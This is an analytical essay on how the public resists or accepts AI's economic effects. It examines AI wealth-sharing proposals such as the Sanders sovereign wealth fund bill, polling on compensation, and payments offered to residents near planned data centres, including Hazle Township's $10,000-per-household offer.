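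The optimistic statement comes close to testing whether the hope of a gain can weaken resistance. It lowered willingness to sign mainly for the pessimistic petition, by 2.3 points. Only this drop looks like weaker resistance, because only the pessimistic petition asked mainly for protection from AI. The balanced statement mostly reduced support for the optimistic petition, and declining to sign a petition that promotes AI is not a sign of weaker resistance to it.

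The effects were also small and may have been brief. In a follow-up survey about two months later, Battiston and colleagues found no remaining difference in the policies people supported. Only about 3 per cent of participants signed a petition on the real website, and the researchers could not tell which statement the signers had read.

AI has become much more capable since 2024, and people may now react differently. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that Americans still ranked AI only 29th of 39 political issues in January 2026, but that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. A statement that once introduced people to an unfamiliar topic may have less effect on those who have already lost work to AI.

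### What politicians offer

Politicians rarely propose compensation when they discuss AI and jobs. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to classify the speeches and checked a sample of its work by hand. Only 5,317 speeches, about one in 285, connected AI with work. Within these, they sorted the responses that speakers proposed into four kinds:

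- Promoting AI through investment, infrastructure and support for companies accounted for 55.2 per cent of the proposals.
- Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, including bans, workers' rights and taxes on robots.
- Training made up 20.6 per cent.
- Compensation made up 2.3 per cent, even though the category included basic income, unemployment benefits and shorter working hours.

Regulation does not necessarily give workers more control either. In a more exploratory analysis, the largest topic within regulation was copyright and the protection of creative industries. Algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight made up 13 per cent of the regulation proposals, or about 3 per cent of all proposals, so parliaments discussed control at work about as rarely as compensation.

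Radical-left politicians described AI as a threat to workers in about nine out of ten of their speeches that took a clear view. Radical-right politicians, like other parties on the right, mostly described it as an opportunity. Yet some radical-right voters have jobs that machines could take, and if these voters blame immigration for losses that AI causes, their party has little reason to correct them. Social democrats, the traditional allies of trade unions, were divided but on balance favoured promoting AI.

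Parties may have seen little need for compensation because few people had clearly lost work to AI by April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could change this. Speeches are also a poor guide to laws, since governments can expand benefits without mentioning AI.

### Cash, shares or control

In 2026, companies and politicians in the United States proposed several ways to share the wealth from AI. The proposals differ in whether they would give the public only money, a share of ownership, or power over the companies.

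The simplest proposals would pay people cash. Alex Bores, a congressional candidate, proposed an AI dividend as a kind of insurance for workers who lose their jobs. Elon Musk called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque. Such payments could make recipients much better off, but they would not give anyone a vote in an AI company, and a later government could cut them.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake "in AI-driven economic growth". According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy, and OpenAI itself warns in the paper that the gains could concentrate in firms like its own. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports wider ownership on the grounds that wealth will increasingly go to those who "own the robots".

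A stake in growth is mainly a claim on income. A fund that spread its money so widely would own only a small part of each company, so even with voting rights it could rarely decide a vote, as happened with Sweden's wage-earner funds. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticizes the proposed fund's "vague mechanisms". In June, OpenAI said it had received more than 400 responses to its ideas and was considering who should get research grants, so the fund was still far from a detailed plan.

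OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). This would give the government some of the profits but little control. It could also make the government a worse regulator, because strict rules would reduce the value of its shares. President Trump also took up the idea of sharing AI wealth, and promised in June that "the public will become very rich". Zuckerman warns in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

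Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking control as well as money. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced on 18 June 2026, would work in four steps:

1. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from large AI models, AI data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses as well would have to separate them.
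2. Each AI company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. Whenever it later issued shares to anyone else, it would owe the government the same number again.
3. A seven-member commission would cast the votes attached to these shares and choose as many directors as they allowed. The directors could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit.
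4. Each year, Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's value, minus running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing.

The Sanders bill would end the old owners' majority immediately, whereas Meidner's original Swedish plan would have taken decades. Under the bill, the government would receive half of every class of share, so a founder could not keep control through shares with extra votes. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one.

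The public would control the commission only indirectly, by voting for the president and Congress. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, and they would have to publish how they voted.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that the fund could start by paying everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. A yearly payout of 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people, which would leave nothing for services. The payment would also be far less than most people want in exchange for their work. For someone on the typical full-time American salary of about $60,000, even Jacobs's lowest offer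 would be $36,000, which the fund could pay to fewer than 10 million people.

The bill's two aims may also conflict. Fortune (2026) describes the $1,000 cheques as coming from a 5 per cent dividend paid by the AI companies, but Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit. If the companies paid out less than 5 per cent, the cheques would probably have to be smaller, because the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares. This rule protects the commission's votes but limits the payments. Directors who put public safety ahead of profit could reduce the payments further.

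| Proposal | What people would gain | Control over AI companies | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dividend or federal cheques | Cash | None | Proposals by a candidate and a company owner |
| Public Wealth Fund | A stake in a broad investment fund | Probably very little | A policy idea from OpenAI |
| Government stake of 5 per cent in OpenAI | Depends on how the government used the profits | Very little | Reported talks |
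| Sanders bill | Cash or services, if Congress approved them | Half of the votes, through a commission | Introduced in the Senate |

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it did pass, a future Congress could repeal it, but selling half of the AI industry would be harder and more visible than cancelling a payment.

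### How the question changes the answer

American polls seem to show majorities for quite different things. The table gives slightly shortened versions of the choices in three of these polls, all from 2026.

| Poll of US adults | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March, 6,594 people | The government should ensure there are good-paying new jobs for workers who lose theirs to AI | 54% |
| | The government should give people money directly to meet their basic needs | 17% |
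| | Neither | 15% |
| June, 1,000 people, who could choose several policies | Tax AI companies and data centres to pay all Americans a dividend | 40% |
| | Free retraining for all workers | 37% |
| | Ban the use of AI | 18% |
| | Do nothing | 9% |
| July, 1,690 people | Force AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund | 69% in favour |

The first poll, by Blue Rose Research, made people choose between jobs and money. It described the jobs as well paid and the money as enough for basic needs, so the jobs sounded like the better offer. In the second poll, from Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), people could support more than one policy. The dividend got the most support, but its lead over retraining was smaller than the margin of error. The 60 per cent who did not tick the dividend did not necessarily oppose it.

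The third poll, also by Verasight, comes from *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc notes that survey wording can affect such results, and that critics of public ownership object to taking private property and fear it would discourage investment. People can easily support a policy that nobody has campaigned against yet, and Sweden's wage-earner funds lost much of their support once businesses campaigned against them.

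Blue Rose Research concludes that the public does not want the government to run the AI industry or hand out cheques. Its published questions support the claim about cheques better than the claim about running the industry, because none of them covers public ownership. The company also tests which messages help Democrats, so it has a practical interest in finding a popular one. In its poll, 64 per cent of Americans said the country is "rigged for the elite", which suggests that many people feel they lack influence. But 65 per cent most wanted changes to basic economic needs such as health care and the cost of groceries.

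The popularity of guaranteed jobs does not show that people want the leverage that work used to bring. A government could create a job to give someone an income and a purpose, even if nobody needed the work done. A strike by people in such jobs would put little pressure on their employer. If people want jobs mainly for purpose and company, they may not mind having little leverage, but they would still depend on the government for those jobs.

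None of these polls separates the wish for money from the wish for control. Someone who supports taking half of the AI companies' stock may want the $1,000, the votes, or to penalize the companies. A survey could distinguish these motives by randomly offering some people a fund that paid $1,000 a year but had no votes, and others a fund that had half of the votes but paid nothing.

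## Payments to residents near data centres in 2026

In 2026, companies offered money to people living near planned data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI models. These offers are the most direct recent test of paying people to accept AI, since in polls about AI wealth funds people judge money that may never arrive. Many residents objected to the money, much as people in Switzerland had when researchers asked about paying them to accept nuclear waste.

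### When an offer of money lowers acceptance

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When they asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident, acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent, so at least 80 people switched from yes to no. In a second survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), which summarises the economists' 1997 article, adds that the size of the offer made no difference.

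This is the best-known example of crowding-out. A simple sum shows how it could happen:

willingness to accept = sense of duty + value of the money − expected harm

A payment raises the middle term, but it may also weaken people's sense of duty or make them expect more harm. In an invented example, someone whose sense of duty is worth 10 and whose expected harm is 8 accepts the store, because the total is 2. If a payment worth 4 cuts the sense of duty to 3, the total falls to −1 and the same person refuses.

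Other studies disagree about how common this is. In a randomised experiment in Germany with about 10,000 responses, Simora found that yearly payments to the community did not change acceptance of power lines, while payments to households lowered it (*The effect of financial compensation on the acceptance of power lines*). Simora attributes the fall to crowding-out, but *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) adds that the money may have alerted residents to possible harm.

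In *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition among 1,001 Nevadans. The risk to future generations and trust in the Department of Energy mattered more. Their suggested remedies included local control over how the site operated.

*Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which money helped. The proposed payments came with a local referendum, so residents would still have made the decision. That may have made the offer look less like a bribe, though the experiment did not study bribery.

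Payment can also crowd out willingness to accept a facility only if some people were willing without it. Half of the first Swiss group had been ready to accept the nuclear waste without payment. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, found that 21 per cent supported new data centres in their area and 49 per cent opposed them. A country has to put its nuclear waste somewhere, but few people would feel a duty to accept an Amazon data centre. Most Americans who refuse money for a data centre were probably unwilling to have one before they were offered it.

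### Ten thousand dollars a household

NorthPoint Development wants to build 15 data centre buildings on about 1,280 acres in Hazle Township, in the old coal region of north-eastern Pennsylvania. In November 2025 the township's supervisors voted 3–0 to reject the plan (WVIA, 2026). More than 200 residents filled the room, according to the campaign group Food & Water Watch (*Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus*, 2025). NorthPoint appealed to the county court.

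The money came afterwards. In May 2026 NorthPoint announced a $30 million fund, partly to offset higher electricity bills, as The Dallas Post reported while the appeal was pending. In June it sent every household a letter promising $10,000, according to TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household* lists what had become a $165 million package:

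- $45 million for households, enough for 4,500 grants.
- $105 million for the township, at $7 million a year for 15 years, which could pay for a police force or lower rubbish-collection fees.
- $15 million for training, arts, recreation and youth programmes.

Households would receive their grants only when the first building got its occupancy certificate, so they had a reason to want the project finished.

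One resident called the package "bribery" on an opposition group's Facebook page. People in the nearby Eagle Rock neighbourhood feared constant noise, according to Audacy's *Hazle Township data center project halted amid intense neighbor concerns*. One homeowner in the area told WVIA that an appraiser had once valued their view at $35,000 to $40,000. Workers have since cleared trees from part of that view, at an industrial park near the proposed site. If a data centre destroyed a view worth that much, a $10,000 payment would cover less than a third of the loss.

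It is unclear how many households would refuse the money. The township decides on the application, so no resident had to accept or refuse a payment. People who post on an opposition page may also differ from neighbours who would quietly accept.

In May a judge ruled that the township's zoning hearing board should consider the project as a special exception, a use that the rules allow only under certain conditions. On 8 June the supervisors suspended parts of the zoning rules for 180 days while they wrote new ones for data centres, according to Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules*. The suspension ends in early December. In September NorthPoint was still seeking permission to build, so no household had received its $10,000.

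The offer did not end the opposition, but it can't have caused the supervisors' refusal, which came seven months earlier. To find out whether it made residents more hostile, researchers would need to measure residents' views before and after the letter, or compare them with views in a similar township that received no offer.

### Who paid, and when

Elsewhere, companies gave money to places that did get a data centre. The order of events often shows that the money could not have persuaded residents.

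*Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes a case in Michigan. In 2025 the leaders of Saline Township voted to block a $43 billion data centre, part of OpenAI's Stargate project. The developer sued, and the township settled, negotiating a few million dollars for emergency services, farmland preservation and other local purposes. Once it was clear that construction would go ahead, Brian Marl, the mayor of the city of Saline, showed the companies around the city's ageing recreation centre. On the Friday before the groundbreaking, they offered $10 million towards renovating it.

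The $10 million therefore came too late to buy approval, and the township had agreed to the earlier payments under threat of losing in court. Marl was still meeting residents who wanted to stop the project and did not think the gift had changed many minds.

| Place | Benefit | Who paid | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | A few million dollars for local services and farmland | The developer, under a settlement | After the township refused and the developer sued |
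| City of Saline, Michigan | $10 million for a recreation centre | OpenAI, Oracle and other companies | After the settlement, just before construction |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | $50,000 bonuses for teachers | Meta, according to Hoplamazian | Probably after the decision |
| Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania | $14 million community agreement | The developer | Together with approval |
| Ellendale, North Dakota | More tax revenue and lower energy bills | Local taxes and the electricity company's extra profits | After construction began |

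The Richland bonuses were large, but Hoplamazian mentions them only in passing, without saying whether Meta paid the teachers directly or the money came through local taxes. Meta had announced the project in December 2024, so the bonuses probably rewarded people for a decision already made. They also went only to teachers, and might please them without doing much for neighbours who live with the noise.

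Middlesex is the clearest case of a project that offered money and won approval. The township's supervisors approved it 2–0 despite opposition, according to WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026). The agreement may have persuaded the two supervisors, but their votes don't show that it persuaded anyone else.

Ellendale got its benefits without formal negotiation. The town expects its tax base to grow from $3.5 million to $37 million within three years, and its mayor is mostly pleased. But some rents have doubled, pushing families out. A homeowner may have gained while a tenant lost money and a home, so the town's total gain is a poor guide to who has reason to object.

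Some people refused money even when they needed it. In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 linked to a Google project, more than it spends in a year. In Stokes County, North Carolina, where the median income is about $46,000, commissioners approved a data centre in January 2026 whose developer had promised 250 to 500 jobs and up to $40 million for the county's annual tax base. After a public backlash and a lawsuit, the commissioners reversed their approval in April and restarted the process (Skibell, 2026, *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance*). President Trump had won the county by nearly 60 points in 2024 and all five commissioners were Republicans, so the dispute was not between parties.

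Such reversals have become common. Levy (2026) reported in January that developers were increasingly losing local fights. Skibell cites a count by the tracking project Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition disrupted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The count can include delayed projects, so many of them may still go ahead. At least 29 counties or municipalities in North Carolina have passed moratoria on new projects. Inside Climate News' *Echoes of the Past in Pennsylvania Coal Towns’ Fight Against Data Centers* reports that companies proposed over 60 data centres in Pennsylvania in about a year. State senators there have introduced a bill for a three-year pause.

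### The October poll and the November elections

Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,500 registered voters conducted in early to mid October 2026. Respondents could name a one-off cash payment they would accept in exchange for a data center being built near them, or answer that no amount would be enough. A majority said no amount would. Among those who would take money, the median amount was around $10,000, the same as NorthPoint's offer.

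A $10,000 payment would thus satisfy about half of a minority of voters, or perhaps a quarter of all voters. The share could be somewhat larger if many people named exactly $10,000. But the poll questioned individuals, while NorthPoint offered its grants to households, so a couple who each wanted $10,000 would need a $20,000 grant.

The average was far higher, at $146,000, because some people entered $999,999, the most the survey allowed. The average would be about this high if one in eight of those willing to take money entered the maximum and the rest asked for $20,000 on average. Some of the people who entered the maximum may have meant it, while others were probably joking or using the figure to refuse.

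Heatmap's headline is stronger than the poll supports. People often answer differently when the money is real, and those who refuse a hypothetical payment give up nothing. Most of the voters also had no particular site in mind. As Heatmap describes it, the poll didn't include a version of the question without money. The Swiss researchers had such a version, so they could see that acceptance fell when payment was offered.

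When the Annenberg survey asked Americans about a local data centre without mentioning money, about half opposed one, 30 per cent were neutral and only 21 per cent supported one. In the poll, at least a narrow majority of voters refused one at any price. Payments may therefore win over some neutral people but hardly any opponents, though this is only a guess because the two surveys used different questions and samples.

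Opinion may also have worsened during the year for other reasons. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) cites an earlier Heatmap poll in which 44 per cent supported data centres and 42 per cent opposed them. Annenberg's figures may differ partly because its poll offered a neutral answer.

On 21 October Trump urged companies that wanted their data centres to be popular to "pay the community, and/or individuals within the community, a ‘dividend’". The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, had promoted a similar idea modelled on Alaska's oil dividend. Thirteen days later Democrats won the midterm elections decisively, after a campaign that included many attacks on data centres. Heatmap wrote in a subheading that the dividend "appears to have backfired".

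That conclusion is too strong. Few if any voters could have received a payment in thirteen days, and they were also voting on everything else the president had done. His party was unpopular, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so losses would not show that the proposal cost it votes. The poll can't show a reaction to Trump's post because the interviews came first. Better evidence would come from comparing similar districts where developers did and did not offer money, and checking whether their votes had moved together in earlier elections.

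### Noise, or control over AI

Someone who opposes a data centre may want to protect a quiet street or to slow a technology that could make their work unnecessary. Only the second is resistance in the strict sense, because it is an attempt to stop a shift in power. A developer could reduce noise with better walls and a greater distance from houses, but that would not address a resident's worry about AI's effect on jobs.

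Most objections in Stokes County concern the place itself. Residents fear pollution, noise, higher energy prices and pressure on water supplies, and many value the site's Native American and plantation history. People in the same town had earlier fought timber mills, gas drilling and coal ash dumps. They would probably have opposed an industrial project of this size even if it had nothing to do with AI.

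Some residents are also defending their say in local government. At the January meeting in Stokes County, Elijah Evans asked how much money it would take for the commissioners to "deafen your ears to the will of the people that elected you". In Osage County, Commissioner Steve Talburt refused to sign Google's confidentiality agreements, and one of three lawsuits there concerns a lack of openness in government. These people were resisting a loss of control over their town rather than over AI. Offering money to a council that has withheld information from residents could easily make this grievance worse.

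Opposition to data centres may also reflect wider worries about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 42 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, 65 per cent wanted more regulation, and 41 per cent of workers worried about losing their job or hours to it. But the published results don't show whether these were the same people who opposed local data centres. Researchers could test whether AI itself drives the opposition by describing the same building to everyone, with the same noise and water use, and randomly telling some people that it would run AI and others that it would store hospital records. If both groups were equally opposed, AI itself would not be the main grievance.

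Supporters' reasons are not much clearer. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found a few that praised investment or the reuse of waste heat, for example to warm a public swimming pool in Devon. The benefits mentioned were mostly either very large investments or savings for one household or building. People who post about data centres on Reddit may have little in common with those who live beside one.

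### A local veto and its limits

Residents near a planned data centre have an advantage that most people facing economic change lack, because the developer needs permission to build and so has more reason to pay them. A call-centre worker whose employer buys an AI system has no similar hearing at which to object. NorthPoint raised its offer from $30 million to $165 million while it was still trying to overcome the township's refusal, which suggests that the refusal gave residents leverage.

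This veto is limited. Pennsylvania municipalities generally have to allow every lawful type of land use somewhere, so they cannot permanently ban data centres. The Sentinel's *Township authority over data center plans uncertain in Northampton County* (2026) describes officials in Upper Mount Bethel weighing residents' opposition against such legal limits. Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Pauses Data Center Development for Six Months* (2026) reports that state officials gave NorthPoint permits to clear forest and begin construction work in Hazle even though the company had no local approval.

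Developers can also take a refusal to court, as they did in Saline and Hazle. In November 2026 another Pennsylvania developer appealed Archbald Borough Council's denial of zoning (Bolus, *Data center developer appeals Archbald Borough Council's decision to deny zoning*, 2026). In Muncy Township a 100-acre project obtained a "deemed approval", which Pennsylvania law can grant when officials fail to decide in time. A judge has allowed two residents to continue their challenge to it (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center’s ‘deemed approval’ can move*, 2026). Residents who expect to lose in court may sensibly take a payment while they can still get one, even if they object as strongly as before.

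Anti-bribery laws make it hard for a local government to accept money explicitly in exchange for approval, but it can sign binding agreements tied to a project's likely harms, such as limits on water use or payments for emergency services. The city of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated $20 million for community funds, along with clean energy, local hiring and yearly reports from the developers. The reports give residents information they can use later.

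Once a data centre is running, a township can no longer threaten to refuse it. Hazle Township would have to wait 15 years for all of its $105 million, and a developer's promise may be worth little if the developer later sells the site or goes bankrupt. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute warns that a town that has planned around such money could be left scrambling if it stops.
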